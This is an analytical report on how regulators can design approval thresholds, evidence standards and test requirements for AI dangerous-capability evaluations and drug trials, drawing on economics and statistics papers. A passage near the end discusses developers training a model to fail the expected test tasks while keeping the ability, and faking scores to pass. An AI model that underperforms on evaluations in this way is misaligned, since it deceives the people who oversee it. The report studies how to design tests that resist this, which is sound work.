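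AI companies have selected results in this way on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by having users choose between answers from two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few companies could test several variants privately and choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the accuracy of the analysis and replied that other companies were free to submit more models too.

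If all 27 variants were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the best score would overstate their quality by about two standard deviations. In practice, variants also differ in quality, and picking the best one for release is a normal part of product development. A high score therefore reflects both luck and real improvement, and outsiders who see only that score cannot tell how much comes from each.

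The companies on this leaderboard wanted to look capable, but a company that wanted to look safe could use the same freedom to publish its lowest score on a test for dangerous capabilities. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is evidence that companies test many private variants when the rules allow it, but not that they do so to hide dangerous capabilities.

### Evidence that survives optional stopping

Conventional statistical tests assume that the tester fixed the amount of data in advance. A test at the 5% level rejects a true hypothesis 5% of the time. If a researcher checks the accumulating data after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the error rate rises to about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%, and with unlimited checks it approaches 100%. If the researcher instead runs five separate tests and reports only the best result, the error rate is 23%.

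Testers can avoid the problem of repeated checks by using an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. An e-process is a running version that remains an e-value whenever the tester decides to stop. We can construct one for the earlier example from Gekker and colleagues, who count a model as dangerous if its code succeeds in at least 10% of attempts. The evidence against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous starts at 1. Each failed attempt multiplies it by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. These factors compare a model that succeeds 2% of the time with one that succeeds 10% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.90 × (0.98/0.90) + 0.10 × (0.02/0.10) = 1. If the true rate is higher, the average factor is lower, so the evidence does not grow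 on average when the model is dangerous.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a process ever reaches a level L is at most 1/L when the hypothesis is true. If the tester stops on first reaching L, the average value of the process at that point is at least L times the probability of getting there, and that average cannot exceed 1. A regulator that requires a level of 20 therefore limits the error rate to 5%, however often the developer looks at the data. If the model never succeeds, the process reaches 20 after 36 attempts, and each success adds about 19 to the number of attempts needed.

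In the running example, lowering the probability of danger from 30% to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.86 in favor of safety. A dangerous model can therefore reach 10% at most 26% of the time, which is how often it does so with the 74% test.

In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) use this to design approval rules, extending earlier contracts that cover a single trial. A drug company pays an entry cost, gathers data and may stop at any time, and the regulator rewards it according to the evidence. They call a contract null-deterring if a company whose drug doesn't work can't expect to earn more than its entry cost, whatever stopping rule it uses. They prove that a contract that pays only at the end is null-deterring if and only if the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. The regulator doesn't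 need to know how the company weighs money against risk.

For an AI developer that pays $10 million for a test and earns $100 million from release, this means an evidence level of at least 10. If the test costs $1 million, the level must be at least 100. Cheap tests need stricter standards because a developer that loses little by failing is more willing to test in the hope of a lucky result, which is much the same reason as in Felgenhauer and Schulte's model.

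The regulator can also reward evidence in stages, such as by allowing a limited release before a full one. Since it can't take back what the developer has already earned, it bases each payment on the highest level the evidence has reached so far. If the model is dangerous, a payment r at level L comes to at most r/L on average, and these averages must add up to no more than the entry cost. With an entry cost of $10 million, the regulator could allow releases worth $8 million at level 2, another $12 million at level 4 and another $24 million at level 8, since 4 + 3 + 3 = 10.

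The guarantee holds even if a developer knows its model is dangerous, so the developer can rehearse privately without undermining it, as long as the official test uses fresh attempts and counts all of them. The guarantee fails if the developer can leave out failed official attempts or choose among several official tests afterwards. It also covers only what the test measures, so with poor elicitation the evidence of safety can grow as fast for a dangerous model as for a safe one.

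## How do approval thresholds change the tests that applicants bring?

The developer's 74% test only just meets the regulator's 10% threshold, so the regulator does no better on average than if it refused every model. If the regulator could commit to a stricter threshold before the developer chose a test, the developer would choose a more informative one.

### Demanding more evidence than the decision needs

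Suppose the regulator announces that it will permit release only at 2% or below, and the developer believes it. The earlier formula for the developer's best test then gives a sensitivity of (0.30 − 0.02)/(0.30 × 0.98), or 95%.

| Threshold | Sensitivity the developer chooses | Share of models released | Share of models both dangerous and released | Net value to the regulator per 900 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
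| 10% | 74% | 77.8% | 7.8% | 0 |
| 5% | 88% | 73.7% | 3.7% | 332 |
| 2% | 95% | 71.4% | 1.4% | 514 |
| 0% | 100% | 70% | 0% | 630 |

The test raises no false alarms, so the developer loses only releases of dangerous models. If each release is worth $100 million, the 2% threshold costs the developer an average of $6.4 million per model.

If perfect tests existed and cost nothing, the regulator should demand certainty. With imperfect tests, it can set too strict a threshold. If the best available test has a sensitivity of 90%, the probability of danger after a clean result is 4.1%. A 2% threshold then blocks every model and gains the regulator nothing, while a 4.1% threshold gains it 387 units. Even if a 95% test exists, the developer won't pay more than $71.4 million for it, which is the average value of the releases it allows.

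### Why a strict threshold is hard to keep

The regulator has difficulty keeping to a strict threshold once the test is done. Suppose it has announced a 2% threshold, but the developer brings a test with 80% sensitivity and a clean result. The probability of danger is then 7.9%, so on average release does more good than harm. A regulator that decides each case on its merits will approve. A developer that foresees this will ignore the announcement and go back to a test that only just satisfies the 10% threshold.

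Even a small chance that the regulator will hold firm can lead the developer to choose the stronger test. If the developer puts that chance at 10%, it wins release 70% of the time with the 74% test and 71.4% of the time with the stronger one. The break-even chance is about 8%, but it rises to 34% if the stronger test costs $20 million more. A regulator therefore needs a stronger reputation for holding firm when good tests are expensive.

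A law can supply the commitment by preventing officials from relaxing the standard when they are tempted to. American drug law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot approve a drug just because it will probably do more good than harm.

Precedent can have the same effect. Approving one model at 7.9% gains the regulator 0.21 units. If later developers conclude that 10% is good enough, the regulator loses 0.57 units on each of their models. A regulator that expects even one more such application should therefore refuse the first, provided the next developer would learn of the concession and the same or like-minded officials would still be in charge.

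The officials who apply a threshold can change. According to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*, former FDA leaders insisted that the company uniQure run a new trial of its gene therapy for Huntington's disease, with sham surgery for the control group, before they would consider an application. Their successors decided that the existing data were enough for a review, and uniQure applied in September 2026. A company may therefore prefer to wait for new officials instead of paying for a stronger trial. But the agency has agreed only to review uniQure's data, and analysts quoted in BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability* warned companies not to expect leniency. In July, an FDA advisory committee had voted 9–3 against Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

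The uniQure case also shows the opposite failure of commitment, because the regulator demanded sham surgery after the company had designed its study under earlier guidance. If companies fear that a regulator will raise its standard once they have paid for a trial, some won't run the trial.

### Keeping out applicants that expect to fail

So far, the threshold has worked on a developer that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous. A threshold can also discourage applicants that already know their product is bad. Let C be the cost of the test, V the value of approval and α the error rate, meaning the probability that a bad product passes. An applicant with a bad product expects to win αV and pay C, so it stays out if

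α ≤ C/V.

For a $50 million drug trial with a $1 billion prize, the error rate α must be no higher than 5%. For a $1 million AI assessment with the same prize, it must be no higher than 0.1%. In the AI case, α is the share of dangerous models that the test misses, so the test needs a sensitivity of at least 99.9%. If the regulator allowed 5%, a developer that knew its model was dangerous could pay $1 million for a 5% chance at $1 billion, worth $50 million on average.

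Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, trace this approach to a 2016 working paper by the economist Aleksey Tetenov. In such models, the error rate affects both how many bad products enter and how many pass. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give an example of a trial that costs $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that tests a useless drug loses $5 million on average, so only effective drugs enter. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless, even though the trial's accuracy has not changed.

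A cheap test needs a stricter standard, as with the contracts of Chugg and colleagues, because the money an applicant spends on the test is the deterrent. Lowering the error rate sometimes adds little expense. Suppose, as before, that a model is dangerous if its code succeeds in at least 10% of attempts. A rule that requires 29 failed attempts in a row passes fewer than 5% of dangerous models, and requiring 66 lowers this to below 0.1%.

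But this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and the elicitation is good. If there is a 2% chance that the testers failed to elicit the ability, the error rate cannot fall below 2% however many attempts they make. To deter the developer of an unsafe model who would gain $1 billion from approval, the regulator would have to make a failed application cost about $20 million, which it could do by taking a deposit that the developer forfeits after an alarm. Developers of safe models would lose the deposit only through false alarms, though a small company might struggle to raise the money.

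### Letting the applicant choose its own error rate

The C/V rule requires the regulator to know how much approval is worth, and companies have reasons to understate it. Bates and colleagues avoid this problem with "statistical contracts". Before paying for the trial, the company chooses a schedule that caps its profit for each possible result. The regulator accepts any schedule whose cap would average no more than the cost of the trial if the drug were useless. In other words, the cap divided by the cost must be an e-value.

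If a trial costs $10 million, a company that expects a $100 million market can choose a test that passes 10% of useless drugs. One that expects a $1 billion market has to choose a test that passes only 1% of them, because the 10% test would cap its profit at $100 million. So each company picks the right error rate for its market without telling the regulator how large that market is. Bates and colleagues prove that the company will also choose the test most likely to pass an effective drug at that error rate.

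They also prove that a regulator that knows nothing about the share of bad products gets the best worst-case outcome if and only if its contract makes bad products unprofitable. If bad products can earn any profit under the contract and nearly all candidates are bad, approvals do more harm than good. If bad products are unprofitable, companies that know their product is bad stay out, and the worst outcome is that nobody applies.

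The cap is the obstacle because, as Bates and colleagues acknowledge, the FDA doesn't limit prices or profits. An AI regulator could instead limit the number of customers, much as in the staged contracts of Chugg and colleagues. But an attacker may need only a limited release, so even a small cap may not prevent serious harm.

### Applicants that are unsure, and applicants that dislike risk

Few companies are certain that their product is bad. A company that thinks its drug is 90% likely to be useless may still run a $50 million trial if approval is worth $1 billion. If effective drugs always pass and useless ones pass 5% of the time, the company has a 14.5% chance of approval, with an expected value of $145 million. An error rate of C/V, the trial's cost divided by the value of approval (5% here), therefore keeps out only companies that are certain their product is useless.

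Shi and colleagues turn this into a limit on the share of approved products that are bad. The company's decision to pay for a test reveals that it is not too pessimistic, since otherwise it would have stayed out. For a company that cares only about average profit, they show that the probability that an approved product is bad is at most

α(V − C) / [(1 − α)C].

With a $50 million trial and a $1 billion prize, this limit is 100% at an error rate of 5%, so it guarantees nothing. At an error rate of 1%, the limit is 19%. To lower it to 10%, the regulator must set the error rate at about 0.5%, a tenth of C/V. For the $1 million AI assessment, the regulator would need an error rate of about 0.01%, which no available test for dangerous capabilities could plausibly achieve.

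To use this limit, the regulator needs only the cost of the test, the value of approval and the error rate. It doesn't need a prior probability of danger, such as the 30% it relied on in the running example, which a developer might dispute. But the test has to be much stricter, because the regulator must allow for the most pessimistic applicant that would still apply.

Shi and colleagues also cover risk-averse companies, which are easier to deter and, according to the evidence they cite, make up most companies. In one standard model of risk aversion, a company values its wealth by its logarithm. Under this model, a company with $100 million that knows its drug is useless will refuse to spend $50 million on a trial with a $1 billion prize unless the error rate is above 23%. For a company with $10 billion, the figure is 5.2%, almost the same as for a company indifferent to risk. Assessments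 cost the wealthiest AI developers a tiny share of their resources, so a regulator shouldn't count on financial risk aversion to deter them.

### What a strict threshold costs

A strict threshold can also keep out good products. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a regulator that wants to avoid both approving bad products and losing good ones. The regulator first commits to a significance level, which is the chance of wrongly approving a product exactly as good as those already on sale. Each company knows how good its product is, and then decides whether to run a trial and how many patients to recruit.

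The paper shows that at some critical level of strictness, a company whose product is only as good as the existing ones would just break even. At any stricter level, only companies with better products apply, so the regulator approves nothing bad and tightening the rule further can only lose good products. At looser levels, worse products start to enter. The regulator's best choice is therefore never stricter than the critical level, whatever the mix of good and bad products.

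Hossain and colleagues estimate this critical level from public data on drugs. For cardiovascular drugs, they use a median fixed cost of $141 million and median revenue of about $3.6 billion. For cancer drugs, the median fixed cost is about $650 million and lifetime revenue may be $10–15 billion. At around the median revenue, the customary 5% level is close to the critical level in both categories. For a cancer drug that would earn only $5 billion, the critical level is between 10% and 20%, so the customary level may deter companies with effective drugs. Bates and colleagues report that Tetenov found a similarly lenient figure, with error rates up to 15% enough to deter companies with an average useless drug.

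These estimates depend on which costs the company can still avoid. Hossain and colleagues include research and development in their fixed costs, but a company has already paid much of that when it decides whether to run its final trials, so that money no longer deters it. Bates and colleagues count only the final trials, at $50 million, and get much stricter requirements. Their calculation fits AI better, because the developer has usually paid for training before the final assessment, so only the cost of the assessment can still discourage it from applying.

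Hossain and colleagues also argue that an ineffective drug would rarely earn blockbuster revenue, because doctors and later studies would expose it. This argument is less reassuring for a dangerous AI model, which may work well for its customers while harming other people.

In their model, a regulator can be misled if it judges its threshold by the applications it receives. When it relaxes the threshold, companies with products only slightly better than existing ones start to apply. Those products often fail, so the failure rate among good applicants can rise even though fewer good products go unapproved overall. The regulator can't see this improvement in the applications because they don't include the good products that companies never submitted under the stricter threshold.

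The right threshold also depends on what patients lose by waiting. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the harm of approving a useless drug with the harm of rejecting an effective one and, according to Bates and colleagues, recommended error rates from 1% to 30%, depending on the class of drug. In calculations that draw on the 2019 study's figures, Bates and colleagues assume that approving an effective drug for a severe disease does ten times as much good as approving a useless one does harm. A regulator should then approve the drug even if it is 90% likely to be useless. For a milder disease, where the benefit is four sevenths of the harm, the regulator should approve the drug only if it is at most 36% likely to be useless.

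Bates and colleagues object that this analysis takes the supply of drugs as given. If the test had a 30% chance of approving a useless drug, a company could expect to profit from a $50 million trial of a drug it knew to be useless, provided approval were worth more than $167 million. The more lenient rule would attract more such drugs, and the probabilities that justified it would no longer hold.

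### A threshold that depends on earlier results

McClellan's flexible rule, which relaxes the standard when a company is about to quit, is a compromise between keeping a strict standard and avoiding the loss of good products. To see the gain in the running example, suppose the developer runs a long series of public tests, the standard is a 2% probability of danger, and the developer gives up once that probability reaches 50%. The probability starts at 30% and falls to 2% for about 42% of models, which is worth 300 units to the regulator per 900 models. For the other 58%, it rises to 50% and the developer abandons them, even though half are safe.

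If the regulator relaxes the standard to 8% at that moment, the developer might continue until danger looks 70% likely. About a third of the models it would have abandoned are then released, which adds 34 units. The regulator still gains from each release on average, because 8% is below 10%.

A developer that goes straight from 30% to 8% must continue to 2%, while one that has been at 50% can release at 8%. If the regulator offered 8% to everyone, it would lose the better evidence that successful developers can still provide. But once the first developer reaches 8%, the regulator would gain by approving it immediately, so the rule works only if the regulator can commit to it.

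### What the American drug regulator now requires

The FDA recently reduced the number of trials it expects. For decades, it generally interpreted "substantial evidence" as two adequate and well-controlled trials. A 1997 law allowed it to accept one such trial plus confirmatory evidence. In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced that this option would become the default. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains that they changed the agency's policy but not the statute.

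In June, the FDA issued a revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Under the draft, a company can rely on one trial by combining an adequate trial with a strong source of confirmatory evidence, or a highly persuasive trial with confirmatory evidence from early-phase research. Companies can still submit two trials. The agency also removed an earlier passage about one trial being the equivalent of two, and now stresses that a single trial always needs confirmatory evidence. The comment period ran until 22 September 2026. The draft is labeled "not for implementation", and even the final version will not bind the agency.

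Much of this follows existing practice. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 did so with one pivotal trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed all novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of supporting studies fell to one from 2017 onward.

Prasad and Makary acknowledge that if companies tested only useless drugs, one trial would wrongly favour 250 in 10,000 and two trials would wrongly favour 6. But they argue that companies no longer test substances at random, since researchers usually know how a drug is supposed to work and can check whether it has the expected effects in the body. They add that a second trial costs $30–150 million and may take years, and that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one. They reserve the right to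 demand two trials when, for example, a drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial measured only a short-term outcome.

Bates and colleagues had already calculated how such changes affect the incentive to enter. They assumed that the final trials cost $50 million in total and that the company knows its drug is useless. The table gives the company's average profit from applying anyway.

| Approval rule | Chance that a useless drug passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
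|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial at a stricter significance level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| At least one success in two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last rule is more lenient than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, reputational damage and insurers' refusal to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which discourage such gambles. Most companies also don't know that their drug is useless, though Bates and colleagues point out that a lenient rule might make abandoned candidates worth trying, and that the supply of them is nearly endless.

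Under the new default, the effect depends on how well the confirmatory evidence screens out useless drugs. A single trial at the usual significance level passes 2.5% of them. If the trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $10 billion, a company with a useless drug would gain $200 million on average if approval required only the trial. To remove that profit, the confirmatory evidence would have to screen out four out of five useless drugs that passed the trial. To match the error rate of two trials, it would have to screen out 39 out of 40. Laboratory findings and data from related drugs may sometimes be that reliable, but the company usually knows them before it pays for the trial and can use them to choose which drugs to test.

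Prasad and Makary expect a "surge in drug development" in response to the new policy. The screening models also predict more applications, both from companies with good drugs and companies with bad ones. Kaplan's counts can't distinguish the good drugs from the bad, because they record how many studies supported each drug, not whether it turned out to work.

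## What does a minimum standard for the test itself achieve?

A minimum test standard applies to the test itself, whereas an approval threshold applies to the test's result. For example, a regulator might refuse any model that has not gone through a test with at least 95% sensitivity, however reassuring its results on a weaker test.

In the running example, with a prior of 30%, the two kinds of rule have almost the same effect. The developer chooses a sensitivity of 95%, because a higher one would only reduce the number of models it can release. A clean result then leaves a 2.1% probability of danger, and 1.5% of all models are both dangerous and released. Under the 2% threshold from the previous section, that share was 1.4%. At other priors the effects of the two rules differ more. The table gives the share of all models that are both dangerous and released.

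| Prior probability of danger | 10% threshold alone | 2% threshold | 10% threshold and 95% minimum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 5% | 1.9% | 0.25% |
| 30% | 7.8% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 3% |

If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 5%, a developer facing only the 10% threshold runs no test. Adding the minimum standard cuts the share of dangerous releases by 95%. A stricter threshold reduces that share by less, because a model that already looks safe needs only a weak test, or no test, to meet it.

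The standard also protects the public when the prior is wrong. Suppose everyone puts the probability of danger at 5%, but 20% of such models are in fact dangerous. Under the 2% threshold, the developer runs a test with 61% sensitivity, and 7.8% of models are both dangerous and released, compared with 1% under the standard.

The standard achieves less when a model already looks dangerous before the test. If the prior probability of danger is 80%, a clean result on the 95% test still leaves a 17% probability, so the regulator needs its threshold as well.

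A regulator may find a test standard easier to keep to than a strict threshold, which it is tempted to relax once it has seen a clean result. It can apply a test standard to the developer's plan before there are any results, while the developer can still change the test. The standard is hard to keep to when a developer refuses to test a model with a 5% prior, because the regulator must then block a model it would otherwise have permitted.

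### Cost, false alarms and verification

Some developers will drop out if the required test is expensive. On the earlier scale, where a safe release counts as +1 and a dangerous one as −9, 900 untested models with a 5% prior are worth 450 units to the regulator. If they all go through the 95% test, they are worth 835. The regulator therefore gains from the standard if at least 54% of developers still test and apply. At a prior of 30%, the regulator loses nothing when developers drop out, because the models released after a 74% test were worth nothing to it on average. An expensive standard therefore does the most harm when it keeps out models that were probably safe. It also favours large companies. At a 5% prior, a developer whose release is worth $100 million would pay up to $95 million for the test, while one whose release is worth $5 million would pay at most $4.8 million.

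A more sensitive test may also raise more false alarms. Suppose the regulator could require either 90% sensitivity with no false alarms or 95% with some. At a prior of 30%, the 95% test catches 13.5 more dangerous models for every 900 models tested, which justifies blocking up to 19% of the safe ones. At a prior of 5%, it catches only about two more, which justifies blocking at most 2.4% of the safe ones. Compared with no test at all, the 95% test would be worth having at that prior even with a false-alarm rate of up to 45%. So for models that look safe, requiring a decent test matters a great deal, but raising sensitivity by the last few points can easily do harm.

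Developers can ignore a standard that nobody can check. If the prior is 30% and tests are free, an inspector must expose a worthless test at least 28.5% of the time to make the honest 95% test the developer's better choice, or 22.2% of the time for the 74% test. At a prior of 5%, the rate for the 95% test is only 4.75%. If the test costs $10 million, the required rate rises by ten percentage points at either prior.

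To measure the test's sensitivity, the inspector also needs models known to have the dangerous capability. The test would have to detect 59 out of 59 independent cases to show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of such models. A regulator is unlikely to have 59 suitable models. It could train some to have the capability, but a test that detects capabilities that were trained in deliberately may miss ones that arose naturally.

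### Where sellers set the pass mark

DeMarzo and colleagues ask what a minimum standard does when the audience is buyers instead of a regulator. In the earlier example, quality was spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of all tests yielded nothing provable, and sellers settled on a pass mark of 0.414.

DeMarzo and colleagues judge a pass mark by the average squared gap between price and true quality. Because buyers price correctly on average, the gap is smallest when prices vary most. With a pass mark of x, a product that passes sells for (1 + x)/2 and one without a result sells for (1 + x²)/[2(1 + x)]. The variance of prices is therefore

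x²(1 − x) / [4(1 + x)].

This comes to 0.0178 at the sellers' mark of 0.414. The variance is highest where x² + x = 1, at a mark of 0.618, where it reaches 0.0225, an improvement of about 27%. It would be 0.026 if sellers measured quality exactly but could still hide bad results, and 0.042 if they had to publish every exact result. A better pass mark therefore recovers only part of the information lost because certificates are simple and sellers can stay silent.

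The sellers' mark is too low because products that only just pass sell for too much. At a mark of 0.414, a product worth 0.5 passes and sells for 0.707, but the silence price of 0.414 would have been closer to its value. Prices become more accurate if every product closer in value to the silence price than to the pass price fails. The mark should therefore lie halfway between the two prices, as 0.618 does between 0.427 and 0.809.

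If 0.618 is the lowest mark the law allows, sellers choose that mark, because a higher one would make silence look better. They still earn 0.5 on average, so the standard costs them nothing as a group when tests are free.

DeMarzo and colleagues prove that when the cost of a test varies among sellers, raising the minimum standard slightly above the pass mark sellers would choose themselves generally makes prices more informative and reduces spending on tests. Only a few sellers stop testing, because the silence price hardly changes near the sellers' own mark. A large rise can end testing altogether. In the uniform example, raising the mark from 0.414 to 0.618 lowers the most a seller would pay for a test from 0.086 to 0.073, so no seller would test if every test cost 0.08. A single outside certifier might also raise its fee in response to a higher standard, which would reduce the number of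 products tested.

In some models, the best standard is a loose one. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, a seller's costs may depend on the quality of the good, and a regulator that wants to maximise transparency prefers a less precise test because more sellers then get certified. Evidence from real markets is limited. In *Raising the Bar*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues studied a policy change that made eBay's certification of sellers more selective. Data from hundreds of product categories supported their model of how selectivity affects quality and established sellers' behaviour. But eBay's badge certifies sellers with a record of many sales, which a new AI model doesn't have.

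### When the developer does more than the standard requires

In the running example the developer meets the standard exactly, because it knows the regulator's threshold. A developer that doesn't know the threshold may exceed the standard. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (Augias and Uhe, 2025) studies a sender that can choose any test at least as informative as a legal minimum. It assumes that the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's average estimate of the unknown quantity and follows an S-shaped curve, rising ever faster at first and then ever more slowly. A developer that is unsure how strict the regulator is can easily have such a payoff, since a small improvement in the estimate matters most in the middle of the range, where the threshold probably lies.

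Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a model with expected safety x gains approval with probability 3x² − 2x³. With no minimum standard, the developer's best test reports the exact safety of models below 0.25 and gives all the others the same result, "above 0.25". Under this test, models gain approval 52.6% of the time.

If the law requires a test to show at least whether safety is above or below 0.5, a developer that reports only this wins approval 50% of the time. It can raise this to 51.6% by reporting the exact safety of every model below 0.5 and lumping together only those above. Before the law, the developer lumped models between 0.25 and 0.5 with better ones to get the weaker ones approved. The law rules this out, so the developer no longer has a reason to hide the differences among models below 0.5. If it lumped them together, each would have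 a 16% chance of approval. Reporting them separately raises the chance to 43% for a model at 0.45 and lowers it by at most 16 percentage points for the worst models.

Augias and Uhe prove that this holds for every smooth S-shaped payoff. A tighter minimum widens the range over which the sender reveals everything. The result depends on the S shape and on a weaker ranking of tests than Blackwell's, one that considers only decision-makers whose payoffs change in proportion to the unknown quantity. A regulator that worries mainly about rare catastrophes may not be one of them.

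### When the regulator does not know which tests are possible

To set a minimum sensitivity of 95%, the regulator must know that developers can reach it. If the best possible test has a sensitivity of 90%, the standard blocks every model. If the developer can easily reach 99%, it still stops at 95%.

*Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) studies a receiver that knows neither which tests the sender can run nor how the sender is biased. The paper assumes that the two share some aims, in that the sender's payoff equals the receiver's plus a bonus that depends only on the decision, such as a developer's profit from a release. If the receiver knew which tests were possible, it could demand the best one and respond to any other with the decision the sender likes least, a method known as "shoot-the-agent". But a regulator that used this method and overestimated what was possible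 would punish every developer, even those that ran the best test they could.

Bergemann and colleagues recommend a quota instead. The receiver fixes in advance the share of cases it will approve, whatever test the sender runs, and approves those with the best results. The choice of test then doesn't affect the number of approvals, so the sender's bonus is the same for every test. Only the interest it shares with the receiver still influences the sender, so it picks the test that serves that interest best.

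Bergemann and colleagues prove that some quota makes the receiver's largest possible regret as small as it can be. Regret is the gap between what the receiver gets and what it could have got with full knowledge of the sender. Any other rule approves more cases under some tests than under others. A sender with a strong enough bias would then choose the less informative test, and the receiver cannot rule this out because it does not know the bias.

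In the running example, suppose the prior is 30% and the regulator can't rule out that the developer has no useful test. Under their method, the quota with the smallest worst-case regret is 23%, or 210 approvals out of 900 models. If the developer turns out to have a perfect test, all 210 are safe, but the regulator could have approved 630, so its regret is 420 units. If the developer has only a worthless test, 63 of the 210 are dangerous, and the regulator is 420 units worse off than if it had refused everything. If a minimum standard guarantees a test with at least 95% sensitivity and no false alarms, the best quota rises to about 67% and the worst-case regret falls to about 30 units.

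The argument fails for a developer that cares only about release, because a quota gives it the same number of releases whichever test it uses. It would then choose the cheapest test, even if the difference in cost were small. Bergemann and colleagues consider senders that are indifferent in this way and assume they choose the test that is worst for the receiver. The best quota is then the one suited to the least informative test the sender could use. With a prior of 30% and no minimum standard, that quota is zero. With the 95% standard it is 71.5%, which means approving every clean result. So the less a developer shares the regulator's aims, the more a quota depends on a minimum standard.

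Quotas also suit a regulator with many similar cases. For a single model, a 67% quota amounts to a lottery weighted by the evidence, and few officials would want to defend that after an accident.

*Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) drops the assumption that the sender and receiver share aims. The sender wants only approval. The receiver knows this but doesn't know how accurate a test the sender can run. In a numerical version of the paper's example, 30 out of 100 projects are good, and the receiver approves a project if it is at least 50% likely to be good. A test that is right 90% of the time gives 34 favourable results, and one that is right 70% of the time gives 42. A sender with the more accurate test therefore gains by hiding it.

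| Test the sender can run | Approvals if the receiver approves every favourable result | Good projects among them | Approvals under a quota of 36 | Good projects among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time | 42 | 21 | 36 | 18 |
| Right 90% of the time | 34 | 27 | 36 | 27 |

With a quota of 36, the sender gets the same number of approvals from either test and has no reason to hide the better one. Gan and Li call their rule "a quota rule with a minimum standard" because the receiver never approves a project whose result leaves it less than 50% likely to be good, even if the quota goes unfilled. In this report, that minimum is an approval threshold, because it applies to the result rather than the test. The sender with the 90% test fills the quota by adding two unpromising projects to the 34 favourable ones, and still meets the minimum because a project in the combined group is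 about 75% likely to be good.

The rule gives developers no extra reward for using a better test. They use it in the model because Gan and Li assume that an indifferent sender (the developer) does what the receiver (the regulator) prefers. If the 90% test cost even slightly more, the regulator would have to offer a few extra approvals or pay part of the cost to get developers to use it.

### Standards on effort, and tests that developers can manipulate

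A regulator that cannot measure a test's sensitivity may instead regulate the effort that goes into it. It could require the test to last a certain number of weeks, use a certain computing budget or include further training of the model on the dangerous subject. AISI's finding that larger budgets reveal more hacking ability gives some support to such rules, but a developer can still use the whole budget on badly chosen tasks.

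Camboni and Carnehl compare certification tests that measure an agent's input, such as effort, with tests that measure its output. Input tests are fragile because output also depends on the agent's ability, so they guarantee nothing about output and can lead to an equilibrium where nobody invests. The best pass/fail test in their model passes agents who either reach a high output mark or reach a lower one and also show enough input.

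An AI standard could take the same form. A developer might meet it by showing that its test finds 95% of the capabilities planted in trial models, or that it finds 80% and the team also spent two months and a set computing budget on elicitation. The 80% minimum would stop a developer from passing on time and computing alone, and the second option would help honest teams that had bad luck with the planted capabilities. This is an analogy, since Camboni and Carnehl's agents invest in their own output, not in a test of it.

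Standards on effort and on results both assume that the model under test behaves as it would in use. But a developer could train the model to fail the expected test tasks while keeping the underlying ability. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study how to design a test when the applicant can secretly falsify its inputs at a cost. The best tests in their setting have an official standard above the one the receiver cares about, and give applicants that fall short some chance of approval.

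An invented example shows why both features help. Models have a true safety score from 0 to 100, and the regulator wants to approve those at 80 or above. Faking costs the developer $2.5 million per point, and a release is worth $100 million, so a developer will fake up to 40 points. If the pass mark is 80, every model with a true score above 40 passes. If the regulator raises the mark to 100, the maximum, models above 60 still pass.

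But it can give developers between 60 and 80 a reason to be honest. A developer whose model has a true score of 70 would have to spend $75 million on faking to reach 100, leaving a profit of $25 million. If the regulator approves a score of 70 one time in four, an honest developer earns the same on average. By the same reasoning, the chance of approval should rise from zero at a score of 60 to 50% just below 80. If scores are spread evenly, a quarter of the unsafe models between 60 and 80 are then released, instead of all of them.

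Developers of safe models pay for this. If a model's true score is 80, its developer has to spend $50 million faking 20 points to be sure of approval. Perez-Richet and Skreta's best tests rely on such falsification by applicants that deserve to pass, because it costs them less than it would cost the others. Relying on falsification would be awkward to write into law, and so would approving a quarter of the models known to be unsafe. They also find that ways of detecting falsification improve the best test, and this may be the more practical route for an AI regulator. The more detection adds to the cost of faking, the narrower the range of unsafe models worth disguising. If faking cost $5 million per point, a pass mark of 100 would completely separate safe models from unsafe ones.

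### Testing with liability, or testing before a release decision

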